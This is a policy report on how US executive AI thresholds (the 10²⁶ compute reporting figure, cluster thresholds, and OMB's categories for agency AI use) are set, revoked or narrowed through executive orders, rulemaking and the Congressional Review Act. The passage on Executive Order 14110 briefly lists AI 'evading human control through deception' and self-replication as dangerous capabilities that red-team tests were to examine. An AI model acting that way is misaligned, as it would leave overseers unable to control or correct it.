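# How AI thresholds set by the executive are loosened or scrapped after a change of government

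## How the executive sets a threshold and how it can undo one

Many rules for artificial intelligence have a threshold, a number or category that decides whether the rule applies. A developer must report to the government if training its model took more than a set amount of computation. An exporter needs a licence if a chip is faster than a set speed, and a federal agency must run extra checks if it uses AI for a listed purpose.

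In the United States, the President or an agency, rather than Congress, has often set AI thresholds. Some of these thresholds rest on authority that Congress delegated to the executive by statute, and others are directives within the executive branch. Later presidents and agency heads can usually change or scrap both kinds without a vote in Congress. How much work that takes depends on the legal instrument that contains the threshold.

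### Training compute

Thresholds for AI models are usually based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model, mostly counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Third Way, a Washington think tank, compares this to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Thresholds for chips are instead based on how fast the chip can calculate.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 10,000 of these chips for a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, the general reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order on AI. In practice it would need more, since chips rarely run at their peak.

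Regulators like training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider, such as a cloud provider, can check it. It also tracks cost, so small developers stay below the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that the burden would fall on a few companies, each doing one or two frontier training runs a year.

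A compute threshold is a crude measure of danger, because compute stands in for a model's capabilities, which in turn stand in for risk. Heim and Koessler accept this and propose using the threshold only as a first filter that triggers notification and testing, with the test results determining which safeguards the developer needs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) casts more doubt on the threshold, because developers now get much of their improvement from "reasoning", in which a model uses extra computation to work out an answer at the time of use. A count of pretraining operations does not include that computation.

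The effect of a fixed threshold also changes over time. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler, so a threshold set at ten times the compute of today's largest training run would cover the largest run in under two years. They see a reason to lower a threshold when better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, and reasons to raise it when evidence shows that the covered models are harmless or when cheaper hardware brings start-ups and academics into scope. An administration that raises a threshold may therefore be correcting an outdated figure or deregulating, and nobody can tell which from the number alone.

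### Why legislatures leave the number to the executive

Speed and expertise are the standard reasons for delegating to agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* puts technical expertise first among Congress's motives. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* adds that a bill can fail at more points than a regulation can, so agencies can write more detailed rules and revise them more often. A statute is harder to pass, but it has more democratic legitimacy and is better protected against legal challenge.

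The institute cites US export controls on supercomputers as a cautionary example. In the 1990s the controls defined a supercomputer by how many million operations it could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the figure, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to spare American manufacturers. Eventually the metric became useless, and for several years the controls did little. If Congress had fixed the figure in a statute, it would have had to pass a new law for each increase.

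The European Union's AI Act also sets a threshold in its text, at 10²⁵ operations, and directs the European Commission to amend that figure as technology develops.

Critics of delegation point out that the officials who write regulations answer to voters less directly than members of Congress do, and that agencies may stretch a broad grant of power. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on a state policy report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that any threshold will become obsolete and that lawmakers must make updating easy. To calm fears of overreach, they suggest a clause stating the purpose that every update has to serve. They worry about an agency stretching a law about extreme risks to cover everyday chatbots, and pay less attention to one that excludes so many models that the law covers few or none. One of their sample clauses would tell the regulator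 to exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk", which a sceptical administration could use to exempt many models.

The wording of the delegation has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Institute for Law & AI expects an agency's definition to survive if Congress expressly told the agency to define the term. If the agency has to argue that Congress implicitly gave it that power, challengers have a better chance, and presumably so does a later administration that wants to read the statute more narrowly.

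### Five instruments, from easiest to hardest to undo

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order (a written presidential directive to the executive branch) | The President | Sign a new order |
| Guidance memorandum | The office that issued it, usually on the President's instruction | Issue a new memorandum, with reasons if a court can review the change |
| Interim final rule (in force before the agency has considered public comments) | The agency, or Congress | The agency changes course in the final version or issues a repealing rule; Congress passes a resolution or a law |
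| Final rule | The agency, or Congress | The agency proposes the repeal, takes comments, gives reasons and publishes a new rule; Congress passes a resolution or a law |
| Statute | Congress | Both houses pass a bill and the President signs it, or two-thirds of each house override a veto |

Presidents routinely replace each other's orders. Ronald Reagan's 1981 order brought most agencies' rules under White House review. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with an order that kept much of the process and is still in force, as amended. He could just as easily have dropped the whole system. Revoking an order does not repeal the regulations that agencies have already issued under it, which must be repealed separately.

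An interim final rule binds companies just as a final rule does, and an agency normally has to issue a new rule to remove either one. The interim rule is easier to reverse mainly because the agency has not yet responded to the public comments, and new leadership can use them to justify a different decision.

A statute is the hardest to undo but still not permanent, since one Congress cannot stop a later one from repealing its work.

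### Repealing a rule takes the same procedure as making it

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedure for federal regulations. An agency publishes a proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and names the legal authority it relies on. Anyone may then comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency reviews the comments and may change the proposal. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and replies to the comments. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. According to the Institute for Law & AI, getting from proposal to final rule takes several months at best and sometimes several years. White House review of significant rules typically adds several more months.

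An agency must generally repeal a rule by the same procedure it used to issue it. *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), cites the Supreme Court's statement of this principle in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). In practice, an agency has to issue a new rule to get rid of an old one (Bowers and Sheffner, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, 2021).

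New administrations try shortcuts around the full rulemaking procedure early on. An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", when that step would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It can also withdraw a finished rule that the *Federal Register* has not yet published. Recent presidents have typically told agencies, soon after taking office, to withdraw such rules and to consider delaying published ones that have yet to take effect. Delaying a published rule is legally riskier than withdrawing an unpublished one, because courts have generally treated the delay as an amendment, which needs the full procedure.

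Procedure is half of the constraint. The agency must also give reasons that satisfy a court, and three Supreme Court cases supply the tests.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned a car safety rule. According to the appeals court's opinion on Justia, federal regulators had required airbags or automatic seatbelts in larger cars built after September 1982 and, a year later, in all new cars. In October 1981, under a new president, they rescinded the requirement, and the insurer State Farm sued. The Supreme Court held that judges must review the rescission of a rule by the same "arbitrary and capricious" standard as its adoption, and that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for changing course. The regulators had failed this test, in part because they had never considered requiring airbags alone. Although State Farm won, the replacement standard began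 its phase-in only in September 1986, four years after the original date, according to a later Justice Department brief.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) lightened the burden of justifying a change of policy. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission ended its long-standing tolerance of a single stray swear word on air. It then found that Fox had broken the indecency rules in two live awards shows, and Fox challenged the new policy. The Court sided with the commission. In Bowers and Sheffner's summary, an agency must explain why it departed from the earlier policy and show that the new one fits the statute, that there are good reasons for it, and that the agency believes it is better, though it need not convince the court of that. The agency must justify the change more fully if it contradicts earlier factual findings or upsets "serious reliance interests", meaning plans people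 made because they counted on the old policy.

Those interests were one reason the Supreme Court ruled against the government in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2012 the department began a programme, known as DACA, that shielded from deportation many people who had come to the country as children and let them work legally. A new administration ended it in 2017, saying it was unlawful. The Court agreed that the department could end the programme but threw out its decision to do so, because officials had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without the other benefits and had not weighed how far people had come to rely on the programme. Because DACA was created by a memorandum, the department could end it without notice and comment, but it still had to give reasons.

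An administration that prepares carefully can pass all three tests, but this takes time and produces a written record that opponents can attack. A legal challenge also requires someone who is able to sue, which is less simple for an AI threshold than it was for car safety. State Farm stood to pay for the injuries that airbags would have prevented. A developer freed from a reporting duty has no reason to sue, and it is harder to say who else could show a court a concrete loss.

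### Where these limits do not apply

The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. The act therefore does not require a president who revokes an order to give notice, take public comment or provide reasons for a court to review.

Export controls are the other large gap in the APA's coverage, and they matter greatly for AI because they govern the sale of advanced chips abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the President the power to impose them, which he exercises mainly through the Commerce Department and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the act, with two cross-referenced exceptions, from most of the APA. The exemption covers the notice-and-comment procedure in section 553 of title 5 and the court review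 provisions in sections 701 to 706, including the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. The tests from *State Farm*, *Fox* and *Regents* therefore don't apply, and a challenger needs another legal basis, such as the Constitution.

The President must still notify one Senate committee and one House committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the export regulations and explain its purpose, but neither committee has to agree.

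The export statute of 1979, which ECRA largely replaced, had a similar exemption, but its section on *Administrative procedure and judicial review* also stated Congress's intent that, where practicable, the public should get to comment on regulations "imposing controls" before they took effect. The statement did not mention removing controls. Section 4821 has no such statement about imposing or removing them.

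A new government can loosen rules quickly by using the same powers that let its predecessor tighten them. In October 2023, BIS waived the usual 30-day wait when it issued an interim rule restricting sales of certain advanced AI chips to China. A later administration could lift such a restriction just as quickly, with the same protection from court challenges.

### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can also cancel a rule itself, either by passing an ordinary law or by using the faster procedure in the Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996. An agency must submit each new rule to both houses and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, before the rule can take effect. Members then have 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. After 20 days, 30 senators can force the resolution out of committee. For 60 days of Senate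 session, a simple majority can bring it to a final vote without a filibuster.

The President still has to sign the resolution cancelling a rule, and presidents do not usually agree to cancel their own rules. The act is therefore most useful just after a change of government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024) counted 20 cancelled rules up to July 2024, 18 of them issued by an outgoing administration.

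Under a "lookback" provision, if an agency submits a rule with fewer than 60 working days left in either chamber's session, the next session gets a fresh review period, which starts on its 15th working day. The service estimated that this made rules submitted from about 1 August 2024 onwards reviewable in the next session, covering close to the last six months of the Biden administration.

GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists 22 rules that Congress cancelled under the Act in 2025, more than in all earlier years combined. None concerned AI, but one of the cancellations removed a threshold, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's definition of the "larger participants" in the market for digital payment apps.

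Some of the targets were not late rules. In April 2026, for example, Congress cancelled a public-land order from January 2023. Congress can reach an old action that an agency never submitted to it, because the period for cancelling the action starts only when the *Congressional Record* publishes a GAO opinion that it was a rule. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) argues that the majority's expansive reading broke the limits in the act's text. Hart-Curran's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) notes that the act bars courts from reviewing what is done under it, so they are unlikely to settle the point.

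The exemption in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) does not name the Congressional Review Act (CRA), so the CRA still covers export rules. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) applied the CRA even to an announcement that Commerce would not enforce an export rule.

Cancellation under the CRA lasts longer than repeal by an agency. The next administration can reissue a rule that an agency repealed, but an agency may not reissue a cancelled rule in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law to allow it. The CRA can also be used to cancel rules that loosen limits. In June 2021 a new Congress and president cancelled a September 2020 environmental rule that had relaxed methane limits for the oil and gas industry. The CRA treats a cancelled rule as though it had never taken effect, so the stricter limits came back.

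## The reporting thresholds of the 2023 executive order

The figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Before then, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had surveyed developers and proposed a regulation that would have required them to report regularly, but it had not finished the regulation when the government changed.

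### What companies had to report

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and from the owners of large computing clusters.

The developers required to report were companies building, or showing an intent to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that was useful in many contexts and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to keep users from these capabilities.

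Such a company had to tell the government about its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned and held the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and how it secured them. It also had to submit the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

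Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

These were duties to inform. Nothing in them allowed the government to stop a training run or block a release.

### The interim thresholds

A definition based on dangerous capabilities is hard to apply before a model exists. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to define and regularly update the technical conditions that would trigger reporting. Commerce had to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until it defined those conditions, the order's own figures applied.

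| What the threshold applied to | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, from machines in one data centre linked at over 100 gigabits per second |

The operations could be integer or floating-point, so a developer could not escape the count by switching to a different kind of arithmetic.

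The cluster threshold is measured in operations per second, and the model thresholds in total operations. A cluster at the threshold, running at full speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run below their peak speed, and at 40% of it the same job would take 29 days.

The cluster threshold was much harder to reach than the model threshold. It corresponds to about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips, whereas about 10,000 could reach the model threshold in a year. A developer that trained for long enough on a smaller cluster might therefore have had to report its model but not the cluster. The biological threshold was lower than the general model threshold, and about 530 A100s could reach it in a week. Presumably Biden's officials thought that a model specialising in biology could become dangerous at a much smaller scale.

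The order also applied the general figure to cloud computing. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that might be useful for malicious cyber activity. In the interim, a model counted as such if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster of the size in the table. Biden based this part on his emergency economic powers, which come from a different statute than the one he used for American developers' reporting duties.

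Very few companies exceeded any of these thresholds. In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds. It also believed that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the general threshold, which Biden had aimed at the next generation of models.

The instruction to update the thresholds specified neither a direction nor a minimum. BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow as the technology spread, and noted that updates to the thresholds might limit that growth, so officials in the Biden administration already had increases in mind. Trump could have kept the order and had Commerce raise the 10²⁶ threshold to a figure that no developer would reach for years, leaving the reporting duty in force but with nobody subject to it.

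### A statute from 1950

A president needs a statute to impose duties of this kind on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which authorises the President to make sure that American industry can supply what the national defence needs. Section 705 lets him obtain information and require reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate to administer the act. The section expressly covers information for studies of whether the country's industrial base can support the national defence. A 2012 order had already delegated this power to Commerce, which had passed it on to BIS.

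The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), gives the fullest defence of applying the act to AI. It notes that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI models. More capable models could improve these products further, so it argues that the government needs to know who is building such models and whether it should stimulate their development. The government would ask about testing and security because the armed forces can't use a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can tamper with. Adversaries might also use the same models to develop weapons, and the government has to know what the models can do so that it can prepare industry for that.

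The first steps of this argument are easier to accept than the last. A count of large computing clusters is plainly information about industrial capacity. A test for self-replication measures how dangerous a product is, which is harder to connect to supplying the armed forces. BIS said the government could use the results to judge whether the defence industry needed investment to counteract the dangers. An opponent can reply that this reasoning has no obvious limit, since most large industries sell something to the military and the government could demand safety data from all of them on the same ground.

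How long the reporting duty lasts is also open to challenge. The act mentions industry studies, which normally end, but BIS wanted quarterly reports for as long as a company stayed above the threshold. It justified this by describing its work as an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry.

The statute's text gave the government good arguments. Section 705 covers mandatory reports as well as studies, and lets the President decide what information is necessary or appropriate. The act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and directly related activities. Such an express grant of discretion carries weight even after *Loper Bright*. But a judge would still have had to decide independently whether the act covered safety reporting by AI developers, and the revocation left that question open.

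Relying on the Defense Production Act let Biden act within weeks and without a vote in Congress, but it also made the reporting thresholds easier for a successor to drop. The Act permits a president to collect this information but does not require it, and it contains no AI threshold for a court to enforce.

### The attempt to write the duty into a regulation

BIS began by using its existing power to conduct surveys. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, it issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. It regularly surveys industries that matter to defence, so it did not need a new rule.

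On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a standing reporting duty in the *Federal Register*. A survey reaches only the companies that officials choose, but this duty would have been placed in the Code of Federal Regulations, where any company could check whether it was covered. A developer or cluster owner above the threshold would have had to notify BIS by email each quarter, including any qualifying activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions to be answered within 30 days. A company that dropped below the threshold would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop notifying BIS.

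The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models but specified how to count operations. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training a neural network, as two operations. It also defined training to include both pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data, and later fine-tuning, for example by reinforcement learning from human feedback. This partly answered the complaint that thresholds cover only pretraining, but it still left out the computation a model uses to answer questions.

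For clusters, BIS proposed keeping the speed threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters with slower connections. It also proposed dropping the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre, which could have brought in clusters spread over several sites. The proposed duty omitted the threshold of 10²³ for biological models, because BIS planned to survey them separately. Within a year, the administration that had written the thresholds was therefore proposing to narrow them in some ways and broaden them in others.

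BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all companies. If 15 companies had shared that equally, each would have spent about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The main burden was probably the risk of a leak about an unreleased model or the security of its weights, which could harm a developer far more than the paperwork. BIS itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act restricts disclosure of what companies submit, unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence.

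BIS also invited comments on the quarterly timetable and the thresholds. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. The objection was to the rule's design, so raising or lowering the threshold would not have resolved it.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the inauguration. That was little time to complete a final rule, and BIS did not do so. The proposal's entry in AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished in mid-November. BIS seems never to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal, and apparently stopped work on it. A proposed rule is not binding, so the new administration did not have to do anything to free companies from it.

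Finishing the regulation before Trump took office would have given the reporting duty only limited protection. The regulation would have survived the revocation of the executive order, because it also rested on the Defense Production Act, and BIS would have had to repeal it separately. But the Biden administration started the rulemaking more than ten months after the order, so any final version would have fallen within the lookback period of the Congressional Review Act. The new Congress and Trump could then have cancelled it and barred BIS from issuing a similar one.

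### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order in a single line of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists presidential actions to be undone. He put the number of actions at 78 in a later White House order. The list also covers orders on climate, immigration, ethics rules and the line of succession in several departments. In the introduction, Trump complains of diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI. He told his domestic and economic policy directors to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

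Three days later he signed an order specifically about AI, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* describes it as a follow-up to the repeal that directs agencies to review their work. The order set out a procedure for this:

1. Trump's science and technology adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser review all actions that agencies took under Biden's order.
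2. With the agencies, they identify any that conflict with the new policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI, or that stand in its way.
3. The head of each agency suspends, revises or rescinds those actions, or proposes to do so, as far as the law allows.
4. Where this can't be finished immediately, the agency grants every exemption that its existing rules permit until it is.

The last step matters most for a threshold in a regulation. An agency that exempts the covered companies while it works on the formal repeal immediately removes most of the rule's effect. The phrase "consistent with applicable law" limits the agency to exemptions that the rule already provides for.

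The revocation did not affect everything in the same way.

| Part of the system | What happened in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Biden's instruction to Commerce to require reports | Ended on 20 January |
| The interim thresholds, and the instruction to define and update them | Ended on 20 January |
| The instruction to propose reporting rules for cloud providers | Ended on 20 January |
| The survey that BIS issued in January 2024 | Needed a separate decision by BIS; what it decided is unclear |
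| The proposed quarterly reporting rule | Had never taken effect; BIS left it unfinished |
| White House memoranda on agencies' own use of AI | Stayed in force until revised, which Trump ordered within 60 days |
| The power to demand information under the Defense Production Act | Survived |
| Voluntary testing agreements between NIST and developers | Not cancelled by the revocation itself |

The power to demand information survived because Congress had granted it. Executive Order 14148 expressly left agencies' statutory authority intact and did not revoke the 2012 order that delegated the power to Commerce. BIS could have sent AI developers a new survey in February 2025 under the same section as before, but it no longer had the President's instruction to do so or the thresholds that determined who had to answer.

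Under the testing agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements were voluntary and did not depend on the reporting duty, so revoking the order did not by itself release either side. The service called them "previous agreements" in July 2026, so it is unclear whether they were still in force. They were a weak substitute for reporting because they did not cover every frontier developer or provide for making the results public.

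### The reasons for revoking it

Trump gave brief, general reasons in the order of 23 January. He argued that existing AI policies were barriers to American innovation and that the country needed AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He wrote that with the right policies, the United States could secure its position as the global leader in AI.

The complaint about ideology applies to other parts of Biden's order, not to the duty to report the size and location of a computing cluster. The order had eight guiding principles, including equity, civil rights and support for workers, and a president who disliked those principles had grounds to scrap the sections based on them. Trump could have kept section 4.2 and revoked the rest, as presidents often amend orders in part. Trump gave no reason in either of his January orders for ending the reporting too, and the law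 did not require one.

The complaint about barriers has more to do with reporting. A developer had to disclose plans and security measures it would rather keep secret, and the government could later lower the threshold or build stricter rules on top of the reports. But BIS's estimates imply a modest burden on at most 15 wealthy technology companies, and reporting did not delay a model's release. If the thresholds held back American AI, it was mainly because companies feared that stricter rules might follow.

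Supporters of reporting, who by 2026 included some Republicans, argue that the government cannot respond to dangers it doesn't know about. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* carries an announcement in which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said the country had "no clear and formal mechanism" for learning when an advanced AI system goes wrong. Mark Beall, head of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said in the same announcement that the government needed "a reliable window" into models with dangerous capabilities. Neither man was defending Biden's order, and the bill they were promoting concerns incidents more than training runs, but their argument for mandatory reports is close to the one BIS made in 2024.

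### One training run under two presidents

Suppose a developer starts a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 10 December 2024, using a cluster that has a capacity just above 10²⁰ operations per second and always runs at full speed. The run takes about 58 days and ends around 6 February 2025.

In December the developer's planned total is five times the general threshold, and the run itself passes 10²⁶ operations on about the 21st. Biden's order requires Commerce to obtain reports on the training and its security, the ownership and protection of the weights, any red-team results, and the cluster. If BIS has sent the developer its survey, the developer must answer.

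Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" the reports, so a developer that has never received the survey presumably has no duty to report until Commerce demands something from it. If the quarterly rule had been in force, the developer would have had to notify BIS by 15 January 2025 without being asked.

Trump revokes the order on the 41st day of the run, after about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. When the run finishes in February, there is no federal threshold. Commerce is no longer instructed to ask about the weights or the cluster. The order also never requires the red-team results, because the developer can only produce them in full once the model exists. BIS could still choose to demand all of this under its statutory power, but the White House is telling agencies to look for obligations to remove. The government would keep any answers the developer gave in December.

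### Federal reporting duties in late 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no general federal duty to report frontier training runs. The closest replacement for section 4.2 is a voluntary arrangement under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine advanced models before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but the emphasis has moved from AI safety to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

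This order also has a threshold, which applies to "covered frontier models". Officials are to define these through a classified benchmarking process based on a model's cyber capabilities. A capability test tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but it is harder for outsiders to monitor. The public would have noticed if Biden's figure of 10²⁶ had been changed to 10²⁷, whereas officials could loosen or tighten a classified test without the public finding out. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials draw the criteria narrowly.

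Besides making requests, the administration has imposed some requirements. The service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's "SI Force" (Super Intelligence Force) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. They also describe the administration as, in effect, currently approving models before release. Officials may therefore learn a good deal about individual models. But these measures do not set a published threshold at which a developer must report a training run, and a later president could drop them as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

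Congress had not filled the gap by then. Moran's bill would make developers of designated models report dangerous incidents to Commerce within seven days. What appears to be the same bill was introduced on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The reporting duty would be in a statute, but Commerce would decide which models meet the capability threshold, so a later secretary could narrow the duty by designating fewer models.

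A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the largest models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks and report safety incidents. It was still waiting for a committee hearing in September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December its Democratic sponsor was rewriting it to expand the incident reporting, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Several states have put the 10²⁶ figure into their own laws, which a president cannot revoke by executive order.

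## The rules for federal agencies' own use of AI

No statute required the reporting thresholds in Biden's order, so Trump did not have to replace them when he revoked the order. But Congress has ordered the executive to have a written policy on federal agencies' own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, issued one in March 2024 under Biden and replaced it in April 2025 under Trump.

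The threshold in both versions is a category of use, not an amount of computation. An agency that relies on AI for certain consequential decisions must test the system, monitor it and meet other minimum requirements, or stop using it. Even a very simple model can fall into the category. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) gives the example of a basic statistical model that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to assess patients' health risks.

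### What Congress required

The AI in Government Act became law on 27 December 2020, in the last weeks of Trump's first term. Section 104, printed in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, gave OMB 270 days to send every agency a memorandum that would:

- inform agencies' policies on buying and using AI, and identify the officials responsible;
- recommend ways to remove barriers to using AI while protecting civil liberties, civil rights and security;
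- identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects;
- provide a template for agencies' compliance plans.

OMB had to publish a draft of this memorandum for comment. It must also update the memorandum within two years of issuing it, and every two years after that for ten years. After OMB issues each version, agencies have 180 days to post either a plan for following it or a statement that they do not use AI and do not expect to.

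The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 added to these duties. Section 7224 requires OMB to consider, among other things, the principles for trustworthy government AI in Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in late 2020. Section 7225 requires OMB to have agencies keep inventories of their AI uses for five years and publish them as far as practicable.

Neither act defines a high-risk category or requires agencies to stop using a system that fails a test. Both came from Biden's 2023 order, which directed OMB to require minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. In its reply to public comments, OMB (2024) also cited its older authority to set binding policies for agencies' information technology. Revoking Biden's order therefore removed the instruction to set binding practices but left OMB the power to do so.

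The AI in Government Act sets no penalty for missing its deadlines. The first memorandum was due by 23 September 2021, and OMB issued it on 28 March 2024, two and a half years late.

### From two categories to one

OMB issued its 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It defines two categories of AI, and a system can belong to both. AI is "rights-impacting" if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or organisation that significantly affects their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It is "safety-impacting" if its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, with "the potential to significantly impact the safety" of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

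OMB's replacement memo, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), merges the two categories into "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on a similar list of interests.

Readers of the two memoranda disagree about whether the new category is narrower. JD Supra's legal commentary *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes it as narrowing the focus to systems with demonstrable, significant consequences. Friedler and Selbst find that it covers largely the same systems. Friedler contributed to the Biden memorandum while working at the White House, so she may be inclined to see its influence in the new one, but the two definitions do overlap heavily. The main omissions from the new definition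 are the environment and the word "potential", which had brought in systems that might affect safety.

The bigger changes are in OMB's lists of uses presumed to be covered. The 2025 list leaves out election infrastructure and many uses in education, as Friedler and Selbst point out. It also leaves out emotion detection, tenant screening and recommendations about child custody. An agency must still check these uses against the general definition. A model used to decide who gets student aid would probably meet it, since the definition includes access to education, but officials now have to reach that conclusion themselves.

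OMB also changed what triggers the presumption. In 2024 it applied when AI served to "control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity. Since 2025 it has applied only when the AI is a principal basis for the agency's decision or action. An agency can therefore argue that a system that merely influences decisions does not trigger it.

### What agencies must do

| Requirement | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
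|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, impact assessment and independent review | Both categories | All high-impact AI | Kept |
| Operator training and human oversight | Both categories | All high-impact AI | Kept |
| Monitoring | Human review at least once a year | Periodic human review, where feasible | Narrowed |
| Discrimination | Rights-impacting AI: test for disparities between groups, reduce harmful ones, and stop if the risk of unlawful discrimination remains | Monitor for effects that may break civil rights law, and plan how to reduce them | Narrowed |
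| Consultation | Rights-impacting AI: consult affected communities | Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate | Narrowed |
| Human review and appeal | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | All high-impact AI, when appropriate | Kept, and extended to safety uses |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Rights-impacting AI | No requirement | Dropped |
| Letting people opt out in favour of a human | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | No requirement | Dropped |
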